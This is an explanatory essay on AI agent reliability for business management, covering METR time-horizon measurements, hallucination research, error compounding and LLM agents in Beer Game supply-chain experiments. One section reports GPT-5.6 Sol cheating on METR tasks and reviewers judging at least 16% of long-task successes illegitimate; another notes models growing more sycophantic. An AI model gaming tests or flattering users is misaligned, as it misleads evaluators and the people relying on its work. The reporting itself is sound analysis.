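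Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the easier range between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had one of about an hour. Some of the rapid growth since 2023 therefore probably overstates how much the models improved. This criticism doesn't apply to the doublings of 2026, which all took place well above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth itself.

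METR treats each human time as exactly known, even when it comes from a few attempts or an expert's guess. A second check, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (November 2026), carried the uncertainty in these times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because the people who fail would often have needed longer than those who succeed. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

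The doubling time is more robust because it depends only on ratios. If METR's human times were all half as long as they should be, every horizon would be halved too, and the slope of the trend line would stay the same. But an error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data can't rule out. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than METR reports.

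### The model that cheated

Neither reanalysis deals with a problem that METR ran into in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated on tasks, and its horizon depended on how METR scored those runs. Metavert gives the three results:

- about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure
- about 71 hours if METR leaves out the runs with cheating
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

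In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts a 20-hour task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester drops those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. On a curve as shallow as Opus 4.6's, a shift in the success rate from 30% to 70% multiplies the time horizon by about 17.

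METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. The highest is 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. An employer would presumably count cheating as failure, which favours the lowest figure, but only if somebody caught it. Sol was an extreme case of a wider problem. In a report covering early 2026, METR's reviewers judged that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

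### From software tasks to management

Even when measured accurately, a time horizon describes performance on unusually tidy work. METR rates its tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, features that tend to make real work harder than a test. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports an average score of 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Their results also drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on a program's score, since code can pass every test and still be something no colleague would want to maintain.

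The people METR times are also new to each task. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. A plant manager who has known the suppliers for ten years would get much more done in that time, so a two-hour horizon represents less work than the manager does in two hours.

Results from actual workplaces are similar. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that horizons measured inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than METR's chart suggests.

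METR's best evidence for step 3 is its 2025 comparison across domains. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but with very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon on management tasks were a hundred times shorter than on software tasks but doubled at the same rate, it would be 6.6 doublings behind, which is about two years at a doubling time of 3.6 months and nearly four years at 7 months.

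The assumption of an equal doubling time is hard to defend, though. A critic of METR's chart, writing on the AI news site Transformer, objects that the tests in other domains share the original's flaws: many of the human completion times are guesses, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train hard for all of them. That would make the agreement between the tests weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI found one test on which progress had not sped up, WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setup, although it also has little early data for the test. If training effort determines how fast models improve, they may well improve more slowly at management than at coding until companies find a way to train for it.

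The time a task takes a person may also be the wrong measure of difficulty in management. The toy buyer can place the Christmas order in ten minutes, and a board can vote to close a factory in an afternoon. METR's method would class both as short tasks, although doing them well requires judging consequences that take months to appear. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time is a good guide to difficulty overall in METR's software tasks, apart from the flat stretch. They recommend checking this again whenever someone builds a time-horizon test for a new kind of work.

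## False statements and errors that build up over long tasks

Time horizons show how often agents fail, but not why or whether anything could catch their errors in time. Step 4, that errors become rare or get caught, depends on both. The errors range from a single false statement, such as an invented delivery date, to an early mistake in a long task that spoils all the work after it.

### Why language models state falsehoods

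In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and his co-authors, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that pretraining would lead to such errors even if every sentence in the training text were true.

A model trained on enough text can get spelling and grammar right in new sentences because they follow patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can only learn the ones in its training text. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample has missed by counting the items that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday examples in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of further examples from the same source will be about people whose birthday never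 appeared at all. A model that imitates its training text will still tend to give a date for these people, and the date will almost always be wrong because only one of the 365 possibilities is correct.

For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove that the following holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the share of the model's answers that are false, s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. δ measures miscalibration, roughly how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies. A well-calibrated model's error rate is at least about the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. With s = 0.2, 364 possible wrong dates per question, a billion examples and δ = 0, the error rate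 is at least 0.19. With a million examples, the third term is larger and the lower bound falls to 0.08.

The bound follows from a more general theorem that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a given statement is valid. The theorem also covers errors that a better model can avoid. For example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because it reads tokens rather than letters, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly. Reasoning can't supply a birthday that the model never read.

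The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A model that always says "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but it is so badly calibrated that δ cancels the bound. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could look up answers in a database and admit ignorance about everything else. The toy buyer's agent should do the same, since today's stock level and a supplier's latest price are arbitrary facts.

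### Why models keep guessing

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests reward it for guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If a test gives no credit for "I don't know" and no penalty for wrong answers, the model will score 70 on average by guessing, compared with 60 by admitting ignorance.

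| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Score if an error costs 1 point | Score if an error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 | −20 |
| Admits ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A company that picks its models by accuracy will pick one that guesses over one that abstains. To change this, Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error, which is 3 points at t = 0.75. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a guess with probability p of being right then gains p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only if p is above t.

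On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the order reversed when the questions stated how errors would be scored.

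### Hallucination rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, does penalise errors in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* test. The test uses difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software to measure what models can recall. Its net score is accuracy (the percentage of right answers) minus the percentage of wrong answers, so subtracting the net score from accuracy gives the percentage of wrong answers. The table shows this percentage for three models, calculated from successive versions of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard.

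| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer, or only partly right | Wrong answers as a share of all that were not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

The last column, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it lacks the right one. In those cases, Fable 5.2 still answers wrongly more often than it declines. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but Fable 5.2 has the better net score because it answers more questions correctly. A model with very little knowledge can also have a low rate. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, as the lowest at 1%.

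Whether a model declines to answer when it should has little to do with how capable it is. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 microbial species that don't exist, and allowed "NA" as an answer. The models made something up 33.6% of the time. The rate was 0.5% for gpt-5-nano, 2.5% for the larger GPT-5, and 92% for the worst model.

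Laboratories' own figures also show improvement. *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra cut factual errors from 53.6% to 16.7% on the company's internal tests. About one response in six still contains an error when the model reasons only briefly.

Search tools reduce false statements, but it is unclear by how much. Blake cites a study by First Page Sage, a marketing firm, in which web search combined with longer reasoning brought the hallucination rate down to 8.6%. 張 (2026), in *AI幻覺問題真的解決了嗎*, a Taiwanese news commentary, cites a February 2026 study in which the best model still averaged a hallucination rate of 30.2% with web search on. Differences in the questions asked could easily explain the gap. Both figures are second-hand, and neither shows that search makes false statements rare.

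In November 2025, even the best models had a net score only slightly above 0 on AA-Omniscience (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later the best score was 67, on a revised set of questions that most models find harder. This is fast progress, but the leader still gets about one question in eight wrong, while errors on some hard reasoning tests have almost disappeared. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions.

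Most of the gain on AA-Omniscience comes from models answering more questions correctly, while they have improved less steadily at declining questions they can't answer. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) quotes a hallucination rate of 48% for Claude Fable 5 in June, which is lower than the rate for either of its successors in the table.

Some kinds of false statement have nearly disappeared. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports a Stanford study in which the newest models hardly ever invented references. It found that almost half of known weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them. Three got worse, including the tendency to agree with the user. A manager's AI assistant with this tendency might endorse whichever order the sales director already favours.

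False statements may also be a fairly small share of AI failures at work. 張 cites an analysis by the company ChatSee.ai of more than 10,000 AI failures in businesses. Hallucinations accounted for under 10%, while failures to carry out a process or to pass a problem on to someone else accounted for 31.1%.

### How small errors add up

As in the earlier 20-step example, a job of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ if each step succeeds with probability p and nobody repairs the failures.

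| Success per step | Job of 100 steps | Job of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent must make errors a tenth as often to do a job ten times longer with the same chance of success. An error rate too low to notice in a chatbot can therefore make an agent useless for handling a month of purchasing.

Because nobody can say exactly how many steps a real task has, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) assumes a constant chance of failure for each minute that the task would take a human. The agent's success rate then has a half-life equal to its 50% horizon, T. Its chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T), so doubling the length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

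If T is the 50% horizon, the horizon for any other success rate p is T × ln p/ln 0.5. A 50% horizon of 12 hours implies horizons of about 3.9 hours at 80%, 1.8 hours at 90% and 10 minutes at 99%. The 99% horizon reaches any given length 6.1 doublings after the 50% horizon does, which is about three and a half years later if horizons double every 7 months, or just under two years later if they double every 3.6 months. Even a 99% success rate would be far too low for the safety equipment in a chemical plant.

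Ord offered the constant failure rate model as a simple starting point that fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve. The one misfit he noticed at the time was in the results for people. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. From that, the model predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but people managed more than 20%. People may be better at recovering from mistakes, or the figures may mix strong and weak performers, with the strong ones making up most of the successes on long tasks.

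### Whether the failure rate stays constant

Later data fit Ord's model poorly. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, for which Ord's formula gives an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, but METR put it at 70 minutes. All six models listed in the section on METR had shorter 80% horizons than the formula gives, by factors of 1.4 to 3.3. The comparison is only suggestive because the 80% figures aren't separate measurements.

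Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption more directly by letting the failure rate change as a task goes on. The chance of success becomes 0.5^((t/T)^k), where k = 1 gives Ord's model and k below 1 means the failure rate falls. Every AI model had a k below 1, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9, while people had a k of about 0.37. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), dropping the constant rate and giving about 0.6 as the typical k for AI agents.

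For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the change works in both directions:

| | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 99% success | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Longest task at 80% success | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Success on a 48-hour task | 6% | 20% |

The new curve predicts better results on very long projects and much worse reliability on short tasks that must go right. It isn't well established either. Hamilton found that it fitted about as well as METR's logistic curve, yet Ord notes that its 99% horizon is a twentieth as long. Hamilton estimates that telling such curves apart at very high reliability would take more than 10,000 tasks, and METR has 228. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and a firm that needs 99% reliability can't use any of these curves to determine how long a task it can give an AI.

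A falling curve also doesn't show that agents get safer as they work. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour on half its tasks, and a 5% chance on the other half. In the first hour, its overall failure rate is 27.5%. By the tenth hour, nearly all the hard tasks have failed, so the failure rate among tasks still running is about 5%, even though neither group's rate has changed. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that curves like METR's are compatible even with a failure rate that rises during each task.

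The same paper reports experiments in which the risk did rise. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, had to work through a chain of simple sums, each using the previous result. It got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but in only 573 when the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. A second open model showed a larger drop.

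So the success rate per step isn't a fixed property of a model, and the formula pⁿ can be too optimistic. Restarting Qwen3-8B at step 25 with the correct value brought its error rate back to the level of the short task. This suggests splitting long jobs into shorter ones and checking the result after each one. However, sums in a list are very different from an agent's usual work, and somebody has to supply the correct value.

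### Catching and repairing mistakes

The main reply to the compounding argument is that agents can notice and fix mistakes. A coding agent, for example, runs its code, reads the error message and tries again. If an agent errs on 1% of its steps but repairs nine errors out of ten, only 0.1% of steps stay wrong, the same as if it had made a tenth as many errors. Its chance of completing a 100-step job then rises from 37% to 90%.

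There is some evidence that agents have learned to adapt when an action fails. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) examined samples of failed runs from an early GPT-4 model and a newer one. The older model tended to repeat actions that had already failed, while the newer one adapted much better. But agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information, as managers often must.

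When no test exists, an agent can compare several attempts and take the majority answer. If each attempt is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three is right 97% of the time. But if the agent always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, the majority is still right only 90% of the time.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* reports Nguyen and Fithian's finding that, in METR's data, repeated runs of an agent on the same task all ended the same way in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%. A second try therefore rarely helps, and an accumulation of random slips can't fully explain why agents fail on long tasks.

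Errors are more likely to be independent when they come from different models. 張 cites a 2026 study in which a system combining three models reached 91.1% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best single model, or about a third fewer errors.

Disagreement between a model's answers to the same question can also warn of an error. In a 2026 study, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system declined to answer if they didn't. This reduced wrong answers for all four models, but it also removed some right ones. A firm may find that worthwhile, as long as a person has time to handle the unanswered questions.

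### Measuring consistency separately

Average accuracy hides whether an agent fails on the same jobs every time or at random. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) borrows from the engineering of aircraft and other safety-critical systems, and separates four properties:

- **Consistency:** whether the agent does the same thing when the conditions are identical.
- **Robustness:** whether it copes when conditions change.
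- **Predictability:** whether it can tell when it is likely to fail.
- **Safety:** how much harm its failures do.

The paper argues that more capable agents don't automatically become more reliable, so capability and reliability need separate tests. An ordering agent could perform well on average and still place very different orders from one run to the next.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a consistency test of 544 prompts that people find easy, in 136 groups of four similar prompts. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the top twelve models scored between 99.3% and 100% when one success in several attempts was enough. When every attempt had to succeed, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed just over 92% of the groups. The failures were concentrated in basic visual perception, where extra thinking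 time helped little, so an agent that only handles text may do better.

For harder work, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data. It found that an agent has an even chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts only on tasks about 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. A 12-hour horizon would shrink to about 5 hours. If runs were independent and followed Ord's constant failure rate, it would shrink to 3 hours. The smaller drop is another sign that failures cluster on particular tasks.

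Failures that cluster in certain kinds of job are easier for a firm to manage, because a trial can reveal which jobs to keep away from the agent. Random failures are harder to find, since an agent that fails on 1% of jobs at random has a 37% chance of completing a 100-job trial without a failure.

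## Language models in the Beer Game supply chain

In a supply chain, one firm's erratic order disrupts the next firm, so errors can spread between agents as well as build up within one agent's task. Researchers study this with the Beer Game, a simulation from MIT that students and executives have played for more than sixty years. It tests step 3, because players must manage stock under delay and uncertainty, and step 4, because the cost of a mistake shows up weeks later.

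### How a small rise in demand becomes a large swing

In the Beer Game, each player runs one of four firms in a supply chain: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor or a factory. Each week, every player receives an order, ships what is in stock, and decides how many cases of beer to order from the next firm up the chain or, at the factory, how many to brew. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players can't talk to each other. A firm pays $0.50 a week for each case in stock and $1 for each case it owes its customer. The beer takes about three weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. The players try to keep the total cost of all four firms as low as possible.

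In the version that Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, describes, customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight a week from week 5 until the end. Suppose the retailer and the wholesaler both start with 12 cases and order whatever their own customer has just ordered, plus enough to bring their stock back to 12. If orders take one week to reach the wholesaler, beer takes two more weeks to reach the retailer, and the distributor always delivers in full, the game goes like this (negative stock is a backlog):

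| Week | Customers buy | Retailer's stock | Retailer orders | Wholesaler's stock | Wholesaler orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 7 | 8 | 0 | 20 | −8 | 36 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 16 | −24 | 56 |
| 9 | 8 | 4 | 16 | −20 | 48 |
| 10 | 8 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 28 |
| 11 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 36 | 0 |
| 12 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| 13 | 8 | 52 | 0 | 104 | 0 |

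When customers wanted four more cases a week, the wholesaler's orders went from 4 to 56 and then to zero. This is an example of the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow from one firm to the next.

Both players ignored the supply line, the beer they had ordered but not yet received. In week 7 the retailer already had 28 cases on the way and ordered 20 more. Sterman compares this to a diner who is still waiting for dinner and orders another each time the waiter passes.

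The standard remedy is an order-up-to rule. The player adds the stock on hand to the stock on order, subtracts any backlog, and orders enough to bring the total to a target. With a target of 12 cases plus three weeks of demand, the retailer would order 20 cases in week 5 and 8 every week after that. If the wholesaler delivered on time, the retailer's stock would be back at 12 by week 8. The single order of 20 is still a small bullwhip, because higher demand requires more beer on order.

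Sterman analysed 11 games played by 44 people, including students and senior executives. Factory orders peaked at 32 cases a week on average, and the teams' costs averaged ten times those of an ordering rule tuned to the game. On average, the players took account of only 34% of their supply line. When Sterman asked them afterwards to sketch what customers had bought, most drew a wave, blaming the customers for swings the players had caused themselves.

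### AI agents in all four roles

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced the four players with AI agents. All four run on the same language model, but each sees only its own firm's stock, backlog, orders and deliveries, and replies with the number of cases to order. The researchers ran 30 games for each main setup and compared the costs with those of 12 Georgia Tech cohorts totaling more than 100 students.

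Over 20 weeks the student teams spent $3,207 on average. The table gives the agents' average costs in dollars, first without help, then with a cap on each agent's spending, then with the current week's customer demand shown to every agent, and finally with both.

| Model | No help | Budget cap | Shared demand | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,351 | 4,383 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,608 | 1,765 | 1,596 |
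| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,235 | 1,559 | 1,063 |
| Qwen | 728 | 708 | 678 | 652 |

The best setup's costs were 80% lower than the students'. Long and colleagues call its model Qwen-3 4B in their text but Qwen2.5 3B in their results table. Either is small enough to run on a laptop.

The choice of model made the largest difference. Moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%, and moving from Llama 3.3 70B to the newer Llama 4 Maverick cut them by 82%. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an earlier article for managers by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, reports that newer models often applied an order-up-to rule, while older ones often gave no coherent reason for their orders. Part of the gain may therefore come from models knowing the textbook rule and now being able to apply it.

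Two models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke basic ordering rules in more than 25% of cases. The earlier article describes these failures as answers in the wrong format, so they don't necessarily show reckless buying. Software could easily catch such errors.

The budget cap worked by stopping panic orders after a stock-out. Extra information had mixed effects. Five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but stronger models did worse with this information than with only the current week's demand. Data on stock and on beer in the pipeline helped little and often made the bullwhip worse. By contrast, *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that sharing information made orders steadier in all four of its AI setups, so a firm would have to test whether sharing information helps its own agents.

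GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44% when the goal was reworded from minimising total costs to minimising a weighted average of backlog and holding costs. Long and colleagues' table shows GPT-5 mini's costs rising from 2,142 to 2,620 and Qwen's from 728 to 1,236, although they call the effect on advanced models negligible.

### Whether students are a fair comparison

Long and colleagues defend the use of students by citing earlier experiments in which experienced managers did about as well in the Beer Game. Using the average student team as the baseline is a bigger problem than using students. Four of the 11 teams spent more than $4,700 each, which pulls the average far above the median of $1,735, even though Long and colleagues had already dropped a twelfth game that cost $208,920. The best AI setup cost 80% less than the average team but 62% less than the median team, and GPT-5 mini without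 help cost 23% more than the median team. The best student team spent $696, slightly less than Qwen without help.

A firm would also want to know whether the agents beat the software it already has. Long and colleagues didn't test an order-up-to rule. Sterman's tuned rule cut costs to a tenth of his human teams' costs, a larger saving than the agents' 80%, but he tuned and tested it on the same demand, and his players were different people from those in Long and colleagues' comparison.

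Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) make a more direct comparison in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*. They tested four recent models in a Beer Game with random daily demand. They chose the order-up-to targets on separate demand data and told the agents how demand was distributed. The order-up-to rule fits in one line of a spreadsheet, but in normal conditions every AI chain cost more than the chain that used it: 4% more with GPT-6.1 Terra, 16% with GPT-6.2 Sol, 44% with Claude Opus 5.5 and 77% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. A chain run by a formula that imitates Sterman's human players cost 116% more than the order-up-to chain.

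The rule has an advantage in such a game because demand follows one known pattern. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) built 1,320 single-firm ordering problems, many with sudden shifts in demand, seasonal patterns or shipments that never arrived. On their profit score, an order-up-to rule with a cap on orders got 0.445, Gemini 3 Flash got 0.494, and Gemini given the rule's recommendation got 0.538. The model detected lost shipments and used seasonal knowledge, such as when people buy swimwear, but it also sometimes treated noise as a shift in demand and lost track of stock in transit. The rule in the study was simple, and a version that checked for shifts might have closed some of the gap.

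### Agent bullwhip

The agents' costs varied widely between 25-week games with identical demand and prompts. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged $3,927 and reached $8,644 in the worst of 30 runs. Qwen's averaged $1,585 and reached $2,847 in its worst run.

Long and colleagues call the pattern that causes this "agent bullwhip." They compute the variance of a firm's order in a given week across repeated runs. Agent bullwhip occurs when that variance grows from one firm to the next upstream, or from one week to the next within a firm. Both happened with Qwen. The retailer's orders barely varied between runs, while the distributor's and the factory's varied a great deal, especially late in the game. The pattern remained when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so the agents themselves were producing the variation.

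A simplified model shows how this can happen. Each firm follows an order-up-to rule, with a target of θ weeks of forecast demand plus a random error of variance σ². It corrects its forecast each week by a fraction λ of the latest surprise. For the k-th firm from the customer, the variance of orders between runs is then at least

2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

The 2 appears because a firm that orders one case too many this week will order one too few next week. With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. If σ² is 1, the minimum variance is 2 for the retailer and about 56 for the factory, so a typical random deviation grows from 1.4 cases to 7.5.

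Long and colleagues had Qwen answer each ordering question 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer, but the runs still differed about as much. They attribute this to weak strategy. The model overreacts to backlogs and neglects beer on the way, and further samples repeat the same reasoning. This explains bad orders better than it explains differences between runs, since an error that never varied would produce the same bad game every time. The formula suggests that voting also failed because the supply chain amplifies whatever randomness is left, so a vote would have to remove nearly all of it.

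### Training and spending limits

Long and colleagues then trained Qwen on the game by reinforcement learning. The program runs a group of games with one shared model in all four roles. For each order, it adds up the firm's costs from that week to the end of the game and compares the total with the same firm's totals in the other games. Suppose the retailer's costs from week 10 onwards are $800, $1,000, $1,200 and $1,400 in four games. The average is $1,100 and the standard deviation is $224, so the week-10 orders score +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes orders with positive scores more likely and the others less likely.

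The model was trained on random demand and then tested on the standard jump in demand from four cases to eight. Its average cost over 25 weeks fell from $1,585 to $952, and the cost of its worst run fell from $2,847 to $1,353. The standard deviation fell from 26% of the average to 13%.

Training a separate model for each firm, on that firm's costs alone, gave worse results than no training. Long and colleagues conclude that agents need feedback from the whole chain. But their best shared model also learned from each firm's own costs, so the improvement may have come from pooling four firms' experience in one model. Either would be hard to arrange between real companies, which seldom show their suppliers their costs.

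A spending limit needs no training. Long and colleagues capped each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand. This cut Qwen's average cost by 22% and the cost of its worst run by 45%, and it reduced the standard deviation to 12% of the average. The result is good evidence for the part of step 4 that relies on catching errors. But a real firm doesn't know total demand in advance, and too tight a cap would block the large orders needed in a real surge.

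### A fire at the supplier

In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) tested how agents behave in a crisis. Four agents run a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier for 12 periods. They can't borrow, can't order more than a truckload of 60 units, and lose any sale they can't fill at once. They can post public messages, but the rules forbid side deals involving money and agreements that hurt customers. In half the games, a fire destroys the supplier's stock and stops its production for three periods. Amar ran three small models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, through six games each.

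The table gives the variance of the supplier's production orders as a multiple of the variance of customer demand. "Pass-through" means each firm orders exactly what its customer ordered.

| Who places the orders | No fire | Fire |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Order-up-to rule | 40.9 | 119.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 130.4 | 178.9 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 52.4 | 110.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.1 | 85.4 |

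The order-up-to rule did badly here because it kept revising its forecast, as in the formula above. With the fixed targets that Joo and colleagues used, the rule passed demand up the chain almost unchanged. The agents' swings came largely from ordering in batches. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions and then ordered a lot at once, although the game has no delivery charge to justify this. Customers still got at least 94% of what they wanted in every game.

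The agents mostly kept to the rules. The software blocked 9 of their 864 orders, eight of them because the company couldn't pay. Amar's keyword filter found no proposals for side deals, though it could have missed some that used other words. The agents had been told that the game recorded violations, and they had no way to pay each other, so these results are weak evidence of what unwatched agents would do with real money.

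The differences between models in the table are also unreliable. When Amar repeated Luna's fire games with the same demand, the factory's ratio in one of them went from 6.9 to 113.4. The fire seemed to make no difference to Luna's factory in the first set of games, but seemed to multiply the swings by six in the second. A firm that tried out an agent for a few months could easily see only calm runs.

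Amar also found that some of the zero orders came from failed calls to the model. In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls failed, mostly because the model reached its token limit before giving an answer, and the game recorded each failure as an order for nothing. Amar rightly counts these separately from bad judgement, though they would have the same effect on a real warehouse's stock.

### A typhoon that may not come

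Joo and colleagues replace the distributor with an importer and put a port between the importer and the factory. On day 11, all four firms receive a warning that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port from day 17 to day 19. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%. The importer's orders take four days to arrive, so only those it places by day 12 can get through before a closure.

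The port normally brings in 4 units a day, so a three-day closure holds up 12 units, and a 50% chance of closure means an expected shortage of 6. Joo and colleagues added a buffer of that size to their order-up-to chain, at the importer only. A buffer half that size worked best. Over 1,000 simulated demand sequences, it saved about 6 cost units per run, or roughly 1%, so even a good response to the warning saves little.

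The table shows how the AI chains responded on the ten demand sequences they faced. The middle column compares their extra orders with the order-up-to chain's when the update pointed towards a closure.

| Chain | Extra orders under the warning | Change in expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to rule with the 6-unit buffer | 1 | −2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.9 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.8 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 | +62 |
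| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.4 | +169 |

The warning raised the average cost of every AI chain. Costs rose on all ten sequences for Opus and Sonnet, but the changes for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. Three of the four models overreacted, and their retailers and wholesalers also stocked up, although the port doesn't supply them directly. This took stock away from the importer, the only firm that needed it.

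Sonnet lost the most, although it didn't order the most. At the importer and the wholesaler, it took account of at most 27% of the supply line, less than Sterman's human players did. At the other two firms, it ordered more when more was already on its way. Terra, Sol and Opus took account of 47% to 90% of their supply lines. Sonnet also kept ordering while the port was shut. When the closure came after a 70% warning, its importer's backlog was three times what it would have been without a warning.

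All four models ran at low reasoning effort with a single prompt, so better settings might well reduce these losses. Showing the agents their total stock on hand and on order is an obvious change to try. Still, a mistake that Sterman measured in 1987 persists in these models, even though they are much newer than the ones Long and colleagues tested.

### Who places the order in practice

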